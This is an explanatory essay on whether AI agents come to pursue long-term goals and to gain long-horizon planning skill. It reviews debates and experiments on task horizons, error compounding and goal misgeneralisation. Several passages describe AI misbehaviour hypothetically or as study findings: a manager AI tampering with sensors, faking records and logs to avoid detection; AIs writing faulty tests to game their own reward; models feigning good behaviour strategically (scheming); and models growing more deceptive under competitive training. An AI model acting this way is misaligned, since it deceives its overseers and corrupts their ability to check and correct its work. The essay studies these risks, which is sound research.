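Developers have commercial reasons to build AI that does more than predict. Ngo expects that if several training methods can produce very capable AI, economic pressure will push researchers towards the ones that produce the most agentic systems, because those will be the most useful. A system with the goal of helping its users understand the world might be worth more than one that only answers questions accurately. He expects this only if problems with controlling such systems don't become serious until AI is close to human level in all areas. If they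 appeared earlier, customers might prefer less agentic systems.

Paul Christiano argues that the demand would be for long tasks in particular, because the short version of a valuable job is often worthless. Making as much money as possible in 100 minutes is very different from making as much as possible in a year, and it is almost useless except in fields like day trading. Useful work involves preparing for the future and acquiring influence that can serve many purposes. Christiano therefore thinks that tasks long enough to be useful will also resemble still longer ones.

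Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that long-horizon AI would give its users much of an advantage, though they expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific research. They argue that for humans to lose control, powerful AIs with long-term goals must exist and must also be the only powerful AIs in several key domains, so that a company or country using short-term AIs would be at a severe disadvantage. They consider this second condition, which they call Hypothesis 2, necessary because a hostile long-term AI would face people equipped with excellent short-term AIs.

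A thought experiment compares a firm that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to a firm that consists entirely of AIs. An adviser in the human-led firm has to explain how a decision will improve something people can understand. For example, selling a product at a loss could gain market share. The AI chief executive could choose strategies that have no such explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that is justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The board would have to trust the AI for years before seeing any benefit.

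Barak and Edelman think that such strategies would rarely be worthwhile, because complex systems become unpredictable beyond a certain point. They use the example of weather forecasting, where sophisticated methods do much better than simple ones over a few days, but no method does much better than a rule of thumb further ahead. If a forecast's error doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends useful forecasts by only two days, and even cutting it to a thousandth extends them by only about 20. An AI with vastly better data and reasoning than its human rival could therefore predict only somewhat further ahead.

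Unpredictability makes elaborate plans less useful when they depend on predicting a long chain of events. This argument is weaker where change is easy to predict, as with motors that wear out at a fairly steady rate or debts that grow by a known percentage. It also matters less than it might seem for an agent seeking power, because unpredictability can make general-purpose resources more useful. A bottling manager that can't predict next year's market has more reason to hold cash, spare capacity and friends in government, since these help in almost any market.

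The essay also uses scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Among Swedish men, doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1.0. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman say that if fast information-processing were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

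Christiano called this the weakest part of the essay. He pointed out that experience matters for running a firm, boards choose imperfectly, and a single test misses many mental abilities. He thought the high pay and above-average scores of chief executives were, if anything, evidence that ability matters. The figures give him some support, because scores rise with the size of the firm. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, while those of firms with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6. If running a larger firm requires longer and more complicated plans, as seems likely, this is the opposite of what the essay's argument requires.

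### Whether long training is practical

A different difficulty concerns training. Suppose an agent gets its only reward at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. About 37 per cent of attempts at a 100-step task will succeed, but only about 1 in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task will. Barak and Edelman conclude that the useful signal may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer, and that developers will therefore train powerful systems on short-term objectives. On-the-job learning wouldn't make up for this, because a worker who takes in 2 million words or word-pieces a year would need half a million years to get through a trillion. (The essay says five million years, but its own figures give half a million.)

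Christiano agreed that this should make AIs worse at skills that can only be evaluated over long periods. He didn't think it would stop them from *pursuing* long-term goals, or from behaving in simple long-term ways, which don't require superhuman skill. He also noted some reasons why the handicap might be small. Almost all long tasks offer plenty of short-term feedback to someone who knows what to look for, and people are bad at long tasks too. (He has described several ways that skill might extend from short tasks to longer ones.)

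Barak and Edelman also hope to separate short-term skills from long-term goals. Developers might extract useful parts from a system that plans for the long term and use them without the goals, as when the chess program Stockfish borrowed ideas from AlphaZero. They might also ask a complex system to explain its reasoning to a simple checker, since checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Christiano didn't find the Stockfish example convincing and said it wasn't clear how to do such an extraction even in principle. He was more sympathetic to checking, and thought that deliberately focusing on narrow, short-term systems could significantly postpone the point at which control problems become fatal, though not indefinitely.

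Finally, Barak and Edelman argue that a long-term goal won't reliably emerge from short-term training unless it correlates with the training objective. Suppose an AI programmer earns reward whenever its code passes some tests, and also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low score today so that tomorrow's code passes easily. They consider this worry unfounded because training maximises the reward for each task separately. But that treats the training objective as the agent's goal. If an agent never had the chance to write its own tests in training, it would behave the same whether it cared about its total score or only about the current task. They acknowledge in a footnote that training on short episodes could produce long-term goals by accident, and suggest that preventing this would be easier than aligning an AI that is meant to have long-term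 goals.

### How correcting faults could lengthen the horizon

Christiano's main objection to the essay is that developers might end up with long-term AIs even if nobody wanted their planning ability. He begins with a company that wants an AI to write good code. The company can read the code and judge the AI's explanation, or run the code and see what users say in the first hour. Running the code usually gives better information, and this matters more as the AI becomes better than the people checking it. But it also rewards the AI for hiding problems, for example by faking user reports or tampering with logs.

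The same thing could happen in the bottling plant. Suppose the owners reward the manager each evening according to a sensor that counts crates, and the manager learns to trip the sensor with empty boxes. A week later the lorry drivers complain, so the owners label that day's behaviour as bad and train the manager on it. The manager may learn to leave the sensor alone, or it may learn to leave it alone only when somebody would find out later, which requires it to consider what will happen next week. If it then fakes the stock records in a way that takes a year to discover, the owners can correct that too, and the manager could learn to consider what will happen a year ahead.

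Long-term goals could also spread in this way without any manager changing its goals. Suppose the owners start with many managers, of which 5 per cent have long-term goals and behave well for strategic reasons. The other 95 per cent want only today's reward and tamper when they can. If each round of checks removes 30 per cent of the short-term managers and none of the long-term ones, the long-term managers will outnumber the others after nine rounds. The 5 and 95 per cent split is Christiano's illustration and the removal rate is an assumption, but the result depends mainly on the long-term managers being better at not getting caught.

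He guessed that tampering had a 40 per cent chance of becoming a significant problem, soon enough to matter, if developers kept using roughly the same methods. He separately gave a chance of about 25 per cent to another route, in which a model already has some long-term goal and scores well in training to protect that goal, as Carlsmith's schemers do. Both figures are for problems that people could still notice and solve, so neither is the probability that AIs take over.

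The basic mechanism doesn't require competition. A monopolist that retrained its manager after every complaint could lengthen the manager's horizon in the same way. But competition makes it harder to stop retraining. A company that trains away each visible fault has a working product sooner than one that stops to find out why the faults occur, and Christiano expected many people to reason that somebody else would take this shortcut if they didn't. He also expected the organisations most willing to take it to be the ones that ended up doing so.

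One participant in the discussion thought that companies would resist this pressure. They compared an AI that fakes its results to a dishonest employee or a sloppy accountant, whom firms spend money to avoid because they bear the losses themselves. Another replied that society would bear the worst harm, as it does with the overuse of antibiotics. Christiano granted that risky tampering would almost certainly cause a company some trouble and affect its profits. But a company can usually train away a problem quickly if it is common enough to affect profits, and quick retraining was what worried him. Self-interest therefore gives a company a reason to act but doesn't ensure that it responds well.

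Barak's answer was to divide the work. One AI would propose a feature and name a simple measure it should improve, such as page load time. Other AIs would write the code, test it and evaluate the result, each with its own objective. No AI would need to pursue the company's profits over a decade. Christiano expected companies to do something like this, but pointed out that they would be relying on AIs they couldn't trust. He compared the managers to people with no software expertise overseeing senior engineers who are building Amazon and care only about looking good today. He was fairly optimistic that such an arrangement could work beyond human level, though far from certain. Good security also matters here, because a manager that can't reach the sensor never starts the cycle of tampering and correction.

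Ngo and Christiano also disagree about how strongly developers select over long periods. Ngo thinks that trial and error on the scale of a year is a very weak force because it is slow, and that most human optimisation consists of deliberate design plus experiments lasting days or weeks. Christiano thinks that people will extensively try several strategies and keep what works, and that it is realistic to gather 10,000 past examples of year-long plans to train on. Competition between developers changes AI goals mainly through what developers intend if Ngo is right, but it could also favour goals that nobody chose if Christiano is right.

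### Whether easily measured goals win out

After deployment, the competition is among the organisations that use AIs. Christiano has argued that goals which are easy to measure are easier to pursue, so the people and organisations that pursue them tend to outcompete the rest and control a growing share of resources. He claims that AI will increase the advantage of easily measured goals, because people can train AIs by trial and error on profits or reported crime, but not on whether citizens are wiser or actually safer. He doesn't claim that competition itself will intensify.

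Ngo replied that this holds only where success depends on people who look at the measurements, rather than on reality. A firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth, and a firm that does everything to keep its customers this month may lose them over the following years. He also doubted that the pressure is strong. The largest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, governments regulate finance and health care heavily, and Ngo thought most major institutions were almost immune to optimisation of any kind. He thought voters did not scrutinise laws closely enough for over-optimised laws to be a danger, and he would have welcomed that much scrutiny.

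Christiano answered that long-term wealth, growth in users and a firm's survival are also easy to measure. Firms can pursue them because they are continuous with short-term measures like this quarter's sales. He thought the advantage came mainly from the internal stability of an organisation that can tell how well it is doing.

The two are closer on time horizon than they seem, because an outcome can be easy to measure and still be far off. The number of crates a plant ships in 2035 will be as easy to count as today's, while the townspeople's pride in the plant is hard to measure even now. If owners replace a manager after one bad quarter, the surviving managers will be those that look good each quarter. If owners wait ten years, or if managers lose their posts only when the plant goes bankrupt, managers that look after their motors will do better. Competition favours concern for the future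 only as far ahead as the consequences affect the competitors, as they do in Ngo's examples.

An experiment with language models gives some idea of what competition does when nothing returns. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and trained the models on how those audiences responded. The paper's headline results were as follows:

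| Contest | Competitive gain | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% gain in vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Instructions to stay truthful didn't prevent these effects. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, although the percentage increase alone doesn't show how common it was to begin with.

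These results are about honesty, not time horizon. Each contest ended once the audience responded, so a false claim had no later consequences for the model. The experiment therefore couldn't reward or reveal concern for long-term reputation. It also doesn't separate the effect of rivalry from that of pressure to please an audience, since a single seller trained to persuade the same customers might also have learned to mislead them. The experiment does support the modest point that selection on immediate success can favour behaviour with harmful delayed effects.

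### Whether the patient eventually win

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long Views Are Coming* that if competition continues for long enough, selection should produce "units" that care about the distant future and can plan for it effectively. These might be organisations, cultures or other things that compete as wholes, and their advantage should eventually be large enough for them to dominate. He repeated the prediction two years later in *Abstract Views Are Coming*.

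The advantage can be small at any one time and still matter if it lasts. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson points out that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will almost certainly survive the next year, but is much less likely to remain profitable for decades. Barak and Edelman may be right that an AI chief executive would be only slightly better than a human with AI advisers, but that difference could still determine which firms exist in a century.

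Suppose patient firms reinvest more and grow by 4 per cent a year, while impatient firms grow by 1 per cent. If patient firms start with 1 per cent of the industry, they will own half of it after about 157 years. The same process could run much faster in an economy of AIs that grow and copy themselves quickly. But the difference in growth must persist, which requires the patient firms' savings to be safe from taxes, theft and war. Some firms must also be patient from the start, because selection between firms can only spread patience that already exists.

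Agents can influence the future without caring about it. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson describes biological evolution as billions of years of fierce competition, which we can see as a contest for control of the future. Organisms succeeded by making later organisms resemble them, yet almost none of them cared about the distant future or could even imagine it. An oak that drops thousands of acorns influences the forest for centuries without a plan. So a long competition can produce effective competitors with no long-term goals, and Hanson's conclusion depends on planning eventually working better than the alternatives. This is plausible where circumstances change too quickly for blind trial and error, which takes many generations to adapt.

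Hanson regards the arrival of long views as wonderful news. He thinks humanity's neglect of the long run is arguably the biggest thing wrong with the world, because it leads people to tolerate avoidable risks to their whole future. He would like to call the date this neglect ends "Long View Day". But he also expects possible fights over which direction the future should take. AI safety researchers fear such fights because an AI that plans for the next thousand years may want a future without people in it.

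Selecting for agents with long-term goals places few limits on what those goals are. The essay *Why might the future be good?* argues that evolution doesn't favour self-interest, because anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, acquire resources and defend themselves, whatever their values are. A charity that wants to help people in 500 years and a bottling manager that wants crates in 500 years would both save and invest. If they did so equally well, competition wouldn't favour either. This is the instrumental convergence thesis again, but with the hopeful implication that kind long-term planners need not lose to selfish ones.

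Agents with long-term values can shape the long run only if they survive until then. In the discussion *why might the future be good*, a commenter questioned the assumption that systems with stable long-term values could outcompete, or at least survive alongside, systems with short-term aims and drifting values. The reply agreed that this was a real gap. It maintained that values about the long term will dominate in the long term, but treated the short term as a separate question. For example, an agent whose plan would win over 157 years can still lose everything in the third year to a rival that cares only about the current week.

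### What remains without rivals

Suppose again that one company trains its manager alone and runs the only plant. On Ngo's account, rivals strengthen the pressure towards long plans, but a sufficiently demanding simulator can also supply some of that pressure, and a goal can extend beyond the episode either way. Competition is therefore helpful but not necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because the managers that competed for the day's glass might have learned to care only about that.

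Christiano's cycle of tampering and correction would also continue if the company had no competitors. The company would find it easier to pause, and might use the extra time to find out why the sensor counted empty boxes. For Barak and Edelman, the answer depends on how large an advantage long-term AI gives its users. Competition can force companies to adopt it only if the advantage is large. Barak and Edelman expect the advantage to be small, so in their view competition isn't sufficient.

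Hanson's argument is the only one that fails entirely without competition, because selection requires competing units. He treats lasting competition as sufficient to make agents attend to large-scale outcomes, given enough time. But that could take far longer than the working life of any bottling manager. For AIs that companies train and replace every few years, competition between developers is likely to matter sooner, because it affects which tasks the next manager trains on and how hastily its owners correct it.

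## How skill at short tasks carries over to long ones

The ability to plan years ahead is separate from caring about what happens in those years. A bottling manager might draw up an excellent six-year plan only to earn tonight's score. Another might want crates for the next six years but be unable to foresee anything past next week.

Skill matters in its own right because companies want agents for long jobs, while long training runs are slow and expensive.

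### From 100 days to 10,000

Paul Christiano thinks a model that performs well over 100 days could plausibly extend its skill to 10,000 days, or about 27 years. In a discussion with Ngo, he described four ways this might happen.

The manager could put off the long-term choices and spend today acquiring money and other flexible resources. Tomorrow it would face a problem that is one day shorter. It may not know whether people will want bottles or cans in 27 years, but cash will buy either kind of machine. This strategy takes little foresight, so it may be easy to learn. But it doesn't help with choices that can't wait, such as where to build the plant. AI safety researchers also worry about this kind of resource accumulation.

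A model can also extend its forecasts by repetition. If it can predict tomorrow's stock of crates from today's, it can feed that forecast back in to predict the day after, and so on. The accuracy of the later forecasts depends on how the errors add up. A forecast that is always 10 crates a day too high will be off by 1,000 crates after 100 days and by 100,000 after 10,000 days. If the daily errors are instead randomly high or low, they partly cancel, and the total error is typically about 100 crates after 100 days and 1,000 after 10,000. Where small errors grow by themselves, as in weather forecasting, repetition stops working much sooner.

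Deductive reasoning depends less on the number of days. If a motor lasts 900 days and a replacement takes 60 days to arrive, the manager can work out that it must order one by day 840, even if it has never seen a motor fail. Christiano observes that deduction seems to extend well from a big, messy set of facts to very different new ones. But the manager needs the facts, and it would have to find them in a maintenance manual because a simulator without wear doesn't contain them.

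A model that has learned to group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours and days into weeks might use the same procedure to group weeks into months and months into years. Christiano compares this to learning a pattern on the numbers 1 to 10 and extending it to 11, 12 and 13. Training that covers timescales from one second to one month spans more than six powers of ten, and extending it to two years adds little more than one.

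Ngo objected that a longer task is often a very different task. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over a year. Increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, but over a year it might mean doing original research. He thought prediction might be an exception. His objection is a good one to the idea of grouping weeks into years, because a year at the bottling plant includes a wage negotiation and a tax audit, which are unlike anything in an ordinary shift.

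Most ways of reasoning are harder to describe than these four, and Christiano expects some of them to carry over to longer periods and others not to. Training on tasks that last 3 seconds, then 30 seconds, then 5 minutes and so on would gradually remove those that don't. For example, a manager that orders bottle caps only when the bin is nearly empty will do well over an hour but run out at the weekend, when the supplier is closed. Training on week-long tasks would correct this habit.

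Week-long training runs can correct only the faults that appear within a week. Even runs of up to a month would not correct a habit of ignoring anything that takes longer than a month to happen. Christiano considered it an open empirical question whether a model that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes would also predict well over 1,000 minutes. He expected a model that predicts well over one day to fail at first over 10 or 100 days, but thought a moderate amount of further training might improve it greatly.

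### When reaching nearby goals is enough

In one mathematical setting, skill over short distances guarantees skill over long ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that receive a target situation g and choose actions to reach it from their current situation s. They measure how far apart two situations are with a distance d(s, g) that reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other. It can differ by direction, since pushing a pallet up a ramp takes longer than rolling it down. But a detour through a waypoint w can never be shorter than the direct distance:

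d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Such a distance is a *quasimetric*. A policy has *horizon generalisation* if being optimal for all start-goal pairs less than some distance c apart implies that it is optimal for all pairs, however far apart.

This depends on a second property, *planning invariance*. Suppose a planner picks a waypoint w on the way from s to g. A policy π is invariant to that planner if it chooses the same action for the distant goal as for the waypoint:

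π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Breaking the journey into stages then gives the agent no advantage, because it already acts as if it had done so.

Suppose a forklift agent moves perfectly between any two points in a warehouse less than 10 metres apart. If its target is 18 metres away, the shortest route passes through a waypoint less than 10 metres away. The agent can already reach that waypoint, and planning invariance means it makes the same move when aiming for the target. It is therefore also perfect up to 20 metres, and repeating the argument extends this to 40 metres, 80 metres and so on. Myers and colleagues prove this for policies that always choose the action that minimises a suitable quasimetric.

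The proof requires the agent to be optimal over short distances everywhere, and the long journey to pass only through situations that also occur in the short ones. Planning invariance alone isn't enough. An agent that moves at random is perfectly invariant to planning, because it behaves the same way whatever its target, but it rarely reaches that target.

In practice, agents lose some skill each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of an agent's success rate that remains after each doubling. They define an agent's *reach* as the sum of its success rates over all distances. If η is 0.1, the reach is only 1.125 times that of an agent with no horizon generalisation. If η is at least 0.5, the reach is infinite, because the range of distances doubles each time while the success rate falls by no more than half.

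An agent with infinite reach can still succeed much less often at long tasks than at short ones. Going from 100 days to 10,000 takes about 6.6 doublings. If the same rule applied to days, an agent with an η of 0.8 would keep about 23 per cent of its original success rate, and one with an η of 0.5 would keep about 1 per cent.

Myers and colleagues first tested the idea on a small navigation task, using travel times from short journeys. They replaced the estimated travel time between two places whenever going through a waypoint was faster, and repeated this until no estimate changed. An agent that followed the corrected estimates extended its skill to distant goals almost perfectly. Among the neural networks they tried, a method designed around the quasimetric rule had an η of about 0.8, while simpler networks that used ordinary distances between their internal representations had about 0.5.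 The methods that gained least from adding a planner were generally the best at extending their skill to distant goals.

A simulated four-legged robot was trained to reach goals up to 10 metres away and then tested on more distant ones. Some training methods generalised to the longer distances much better than others, but none did so perfectly. The quasimetric method also retained more of its success at longer distances than a standard method did in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid.

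Like bootstrapping, horizon generalisation can't prepare a bottling manager for worn motors that never appeared in its one-day shifts. The experiments also don't involve language models, which Myers and colleagues leave to future work.

### How errors compound

Barak and Edelman doubted that training on long tasks would be practical because small risks compound. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Small differences in reliability then have large effects:

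| Success rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

But Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that this arithmetic also works in the agent's favour. The longest task that an agent can complete with probability s is approximately

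H = ln s / ln p

Raising an agent's reliability on single steps from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets it complete tasks ten times as long. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects them. But an agent that makes a mistake on one step in 100 and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes is effectively 99.9 per cent reliable.

To test whether mistakes are independent, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it was shown one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant 99 per cent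 success rate per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50 per cent until about turn 69.

The models got worse partly because they had seen their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to vary the share of wrong answers, and found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as this share increased, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. A model trained to predict text is likely to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were more accurate on long records without errors, but they were still vulnerable to self-conditioning.

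The researchers found the same problem in more realistic simulations, including WebShop, in which an agent looks for products in an online shop. After an agent makes a bad choice in WebShop, it becomes more likely to make another.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models more to succeed at the task than to continue the text. Removing the reasoning from earlier turns may also have reduced the influence of past mistakes.

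Reasoning also let models do far more steps within a single turn. Even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers without it. When models could reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, with at least 80 per cent accuracy. If the steps failed independently, Gemini would need a success rate of about 99.81 per cent per step and GPT-5 about 99.99 per cent, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in length. These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

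### Practising with chains of short problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, found that training a model on short problems is not a very effective way to make it good at long ones, which suggests that long problems require more than reliability at single steps. They joined simple school maths problems into chains, so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. For example, a babysitter's earnings might determine the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet might determine the length of a letter. The model earned a reward only if its final answer was correct.

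A small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 83 per cent of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved about 69 per cent of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35 per cent. Motwani and colleagues compared several ways of training it, with equal amounts of computation for the first three below:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
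|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of one to five, mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| No further training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |

They explain the gap with a second kind of reliability, σ, which covers skills that only matter in longer tasks, such as keeping track of intermediate results. The chance of being correct up to step j is then

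sⱼ = p · σⱼ · sⱼ₋₁

The figures for two-problem chains imply a σ of about 0.51 before training. Practice on single problems raised p but left σ at about 0.49, while practice on gradually longer chains raised it to about 0.79. (This calculation assumes that problems are equally hard inside and outside a chain.)

The results give some support to Christiano's claim about lengthening horizons. A model that had practised on chains of up to three problems solved 15.6 per cent of four-problem chains, compared with 6.7 per cent before training. The model that had practised on chains of up to five also solved a few chains of six, seven and eight, which the original model almost never did, but its success rate on these was below 4 per cent.

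Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of problem. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, and its score on propositional logic rose from 22.9 to 47.1 per cent. Its geometry score fell slightly.

Motwani and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that training directly on long chains requires a number of attempts per update that grows exponentially with length. If the model masters each length before training on longer chains, the number grows only in proportion to length. This weakens Barak and Edelman's argument that the training signal becomes too faint, at least for long tasks that developers can build out of short ones with known answers. Running a plant for six years isn't such a task, because there are no known answers for the years in between.

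### How long a task current models can finish

METR measures task horizons mostly on software work. The group times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50 per cent task horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, from August 2025. After revising its tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

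A model's time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how far ahead the model's plans or goals extend. A model with a 12-hour horizon could have no goals about what happens the next day. Fixing a program might take a person 12 hours even though the result is clear a minute later. Deciding whether to sign a 20-year lease might take an hour, but the consequences last for decades.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

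| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

If every minute of human work in a task carried the same risk of failure, a model's 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly 4 hours, but its estimated 80 per cent horizon is 70 minutes. So the risk of failure depends on more than length, and models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones for reasons that have little to do with it.

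The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made its upper limit hard to find. By May 2026 the chart had reached 16 hours, the figure for Anthropic's Mythos. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that a software engineer's real job may involve projects lasting months or years.

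The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

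The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

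A bigger problem is that the tasks don't much resemble ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences. A computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require the model to use scarce resources efficiently. Managing a bottling plant differs from the tasks in all of these ways.

Success rates on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded more often at tasks that involved monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at those that involved launching them (35 per cent).

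Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do. OpenAI's figures are consistent with his view of current ability, since its agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. But their success rate on those tasks doubled in seven months.

Much of this skill depends on models writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests a leading OpenAI model without written reasoning, on a different set of tasks, and estimates that its 50 per cent horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

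In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning has improved models' coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

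### Longer tasks and unmeasured goals

An agent could therefore become skilled at much longer tasks without getting better at what people want from it, such as running a bottling plant that the town is proud of.

In his discussion with Ngo, Christiano thought that a rating after a week and a rating after a year are basically the same kind of thing, so a model that generalises well might get from one to the other. He thought that what people really care about is something different, which they can barely define. Ngo hoped that models would learn a general motivation to follow instructions, which need not favour easily measured goals. Christiano replied that models could just as naturally learn to do whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly. He thought it completely unclear that extending skill to longer horizons would also extend it from goals people can measure to goals they can't.

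## What experiments show about goals carrying over

No published experiment appears to have shown an agent trained only on short episodes acquiring a goal that outlasts them. Researchers have studied related questions. They have observed agents carrying habits from short episodes into longer ones, tracked which goals survive further training, and found that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in many other situations. They have also asked language models to choose between money now and money later.

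Most of this work is about the content of a goal, not its horizon. A bottling manager that learned to ship crates but chases green lights in the real plant has a goal with the wrong content, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it cares about next year's lights. A manager that gives up 10 crates today to ship 30 next year does show something about its horizon, but few experiments offer an agent that choice.

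### Habits that carried over too far

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, collected cases in which a system learned from correct feedback and kept its skills in a new situation, but used them for the wrong goal. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can interpret the system as pursuing that goal, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal.

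One of their cases is Tree Gridworld, a 10-by-10 grid that starts with 10 trees. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. When fewer than 10 trees are standing, a new one appears at each step with probability

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × ln(1 + n) / ln 11)

where n is the number of trees left. The probability is about 29 per cent with nine trees and 9 per cent with one, but only one in a million on a bare grid. The agent therefore does best in the long run if it chops less when trees are scarce.

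This environment never resets, and the agent keeps learning as it acts. At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything. At that stage any improvement in chopping earned more reward, so training favoured an agent whose goal was to chop as fast as possible just as much as one whose goal was to chop sustainably. The agent then became skilled enough to clear the grid. Most of the 256 copies of the environment lost all their trees, and the reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees and the reward recovered.

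The recovery depended on the tiny minimum chance of regrowth. If all 256 grids were bare, a tree would appear on one of them about every 3,900 steps. When Shah and colleagues set that minimum to zero, the trees never came back.

At its first peak the agent looked short-sighted, but the experiment can't show whether it failed to foresee the shortage or foresaw it and gave it no weight. The first explanation is simpler, because the agent had little experience of bare grids. Training could eventually correct the behaviour, since the shortage reduced the agent's later rewards. If the developers had replanted the grid after every short episode, the agent would have had little reason to spare the last trees.

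Another of their cases, Monster Gridworld, is closer to the question because some agents were tested on longer episodes than they were trained on. On a 14-by-14 grid, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn no points, but each one destroys a monster on contact. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes.

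Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. Later the agent has often destroyed all the monsters, and shields become useless. Agents trained on 25-step episodes adjusted somewhat once the monsters were gone, but they kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step ones, because their training had included stretches without monsters.

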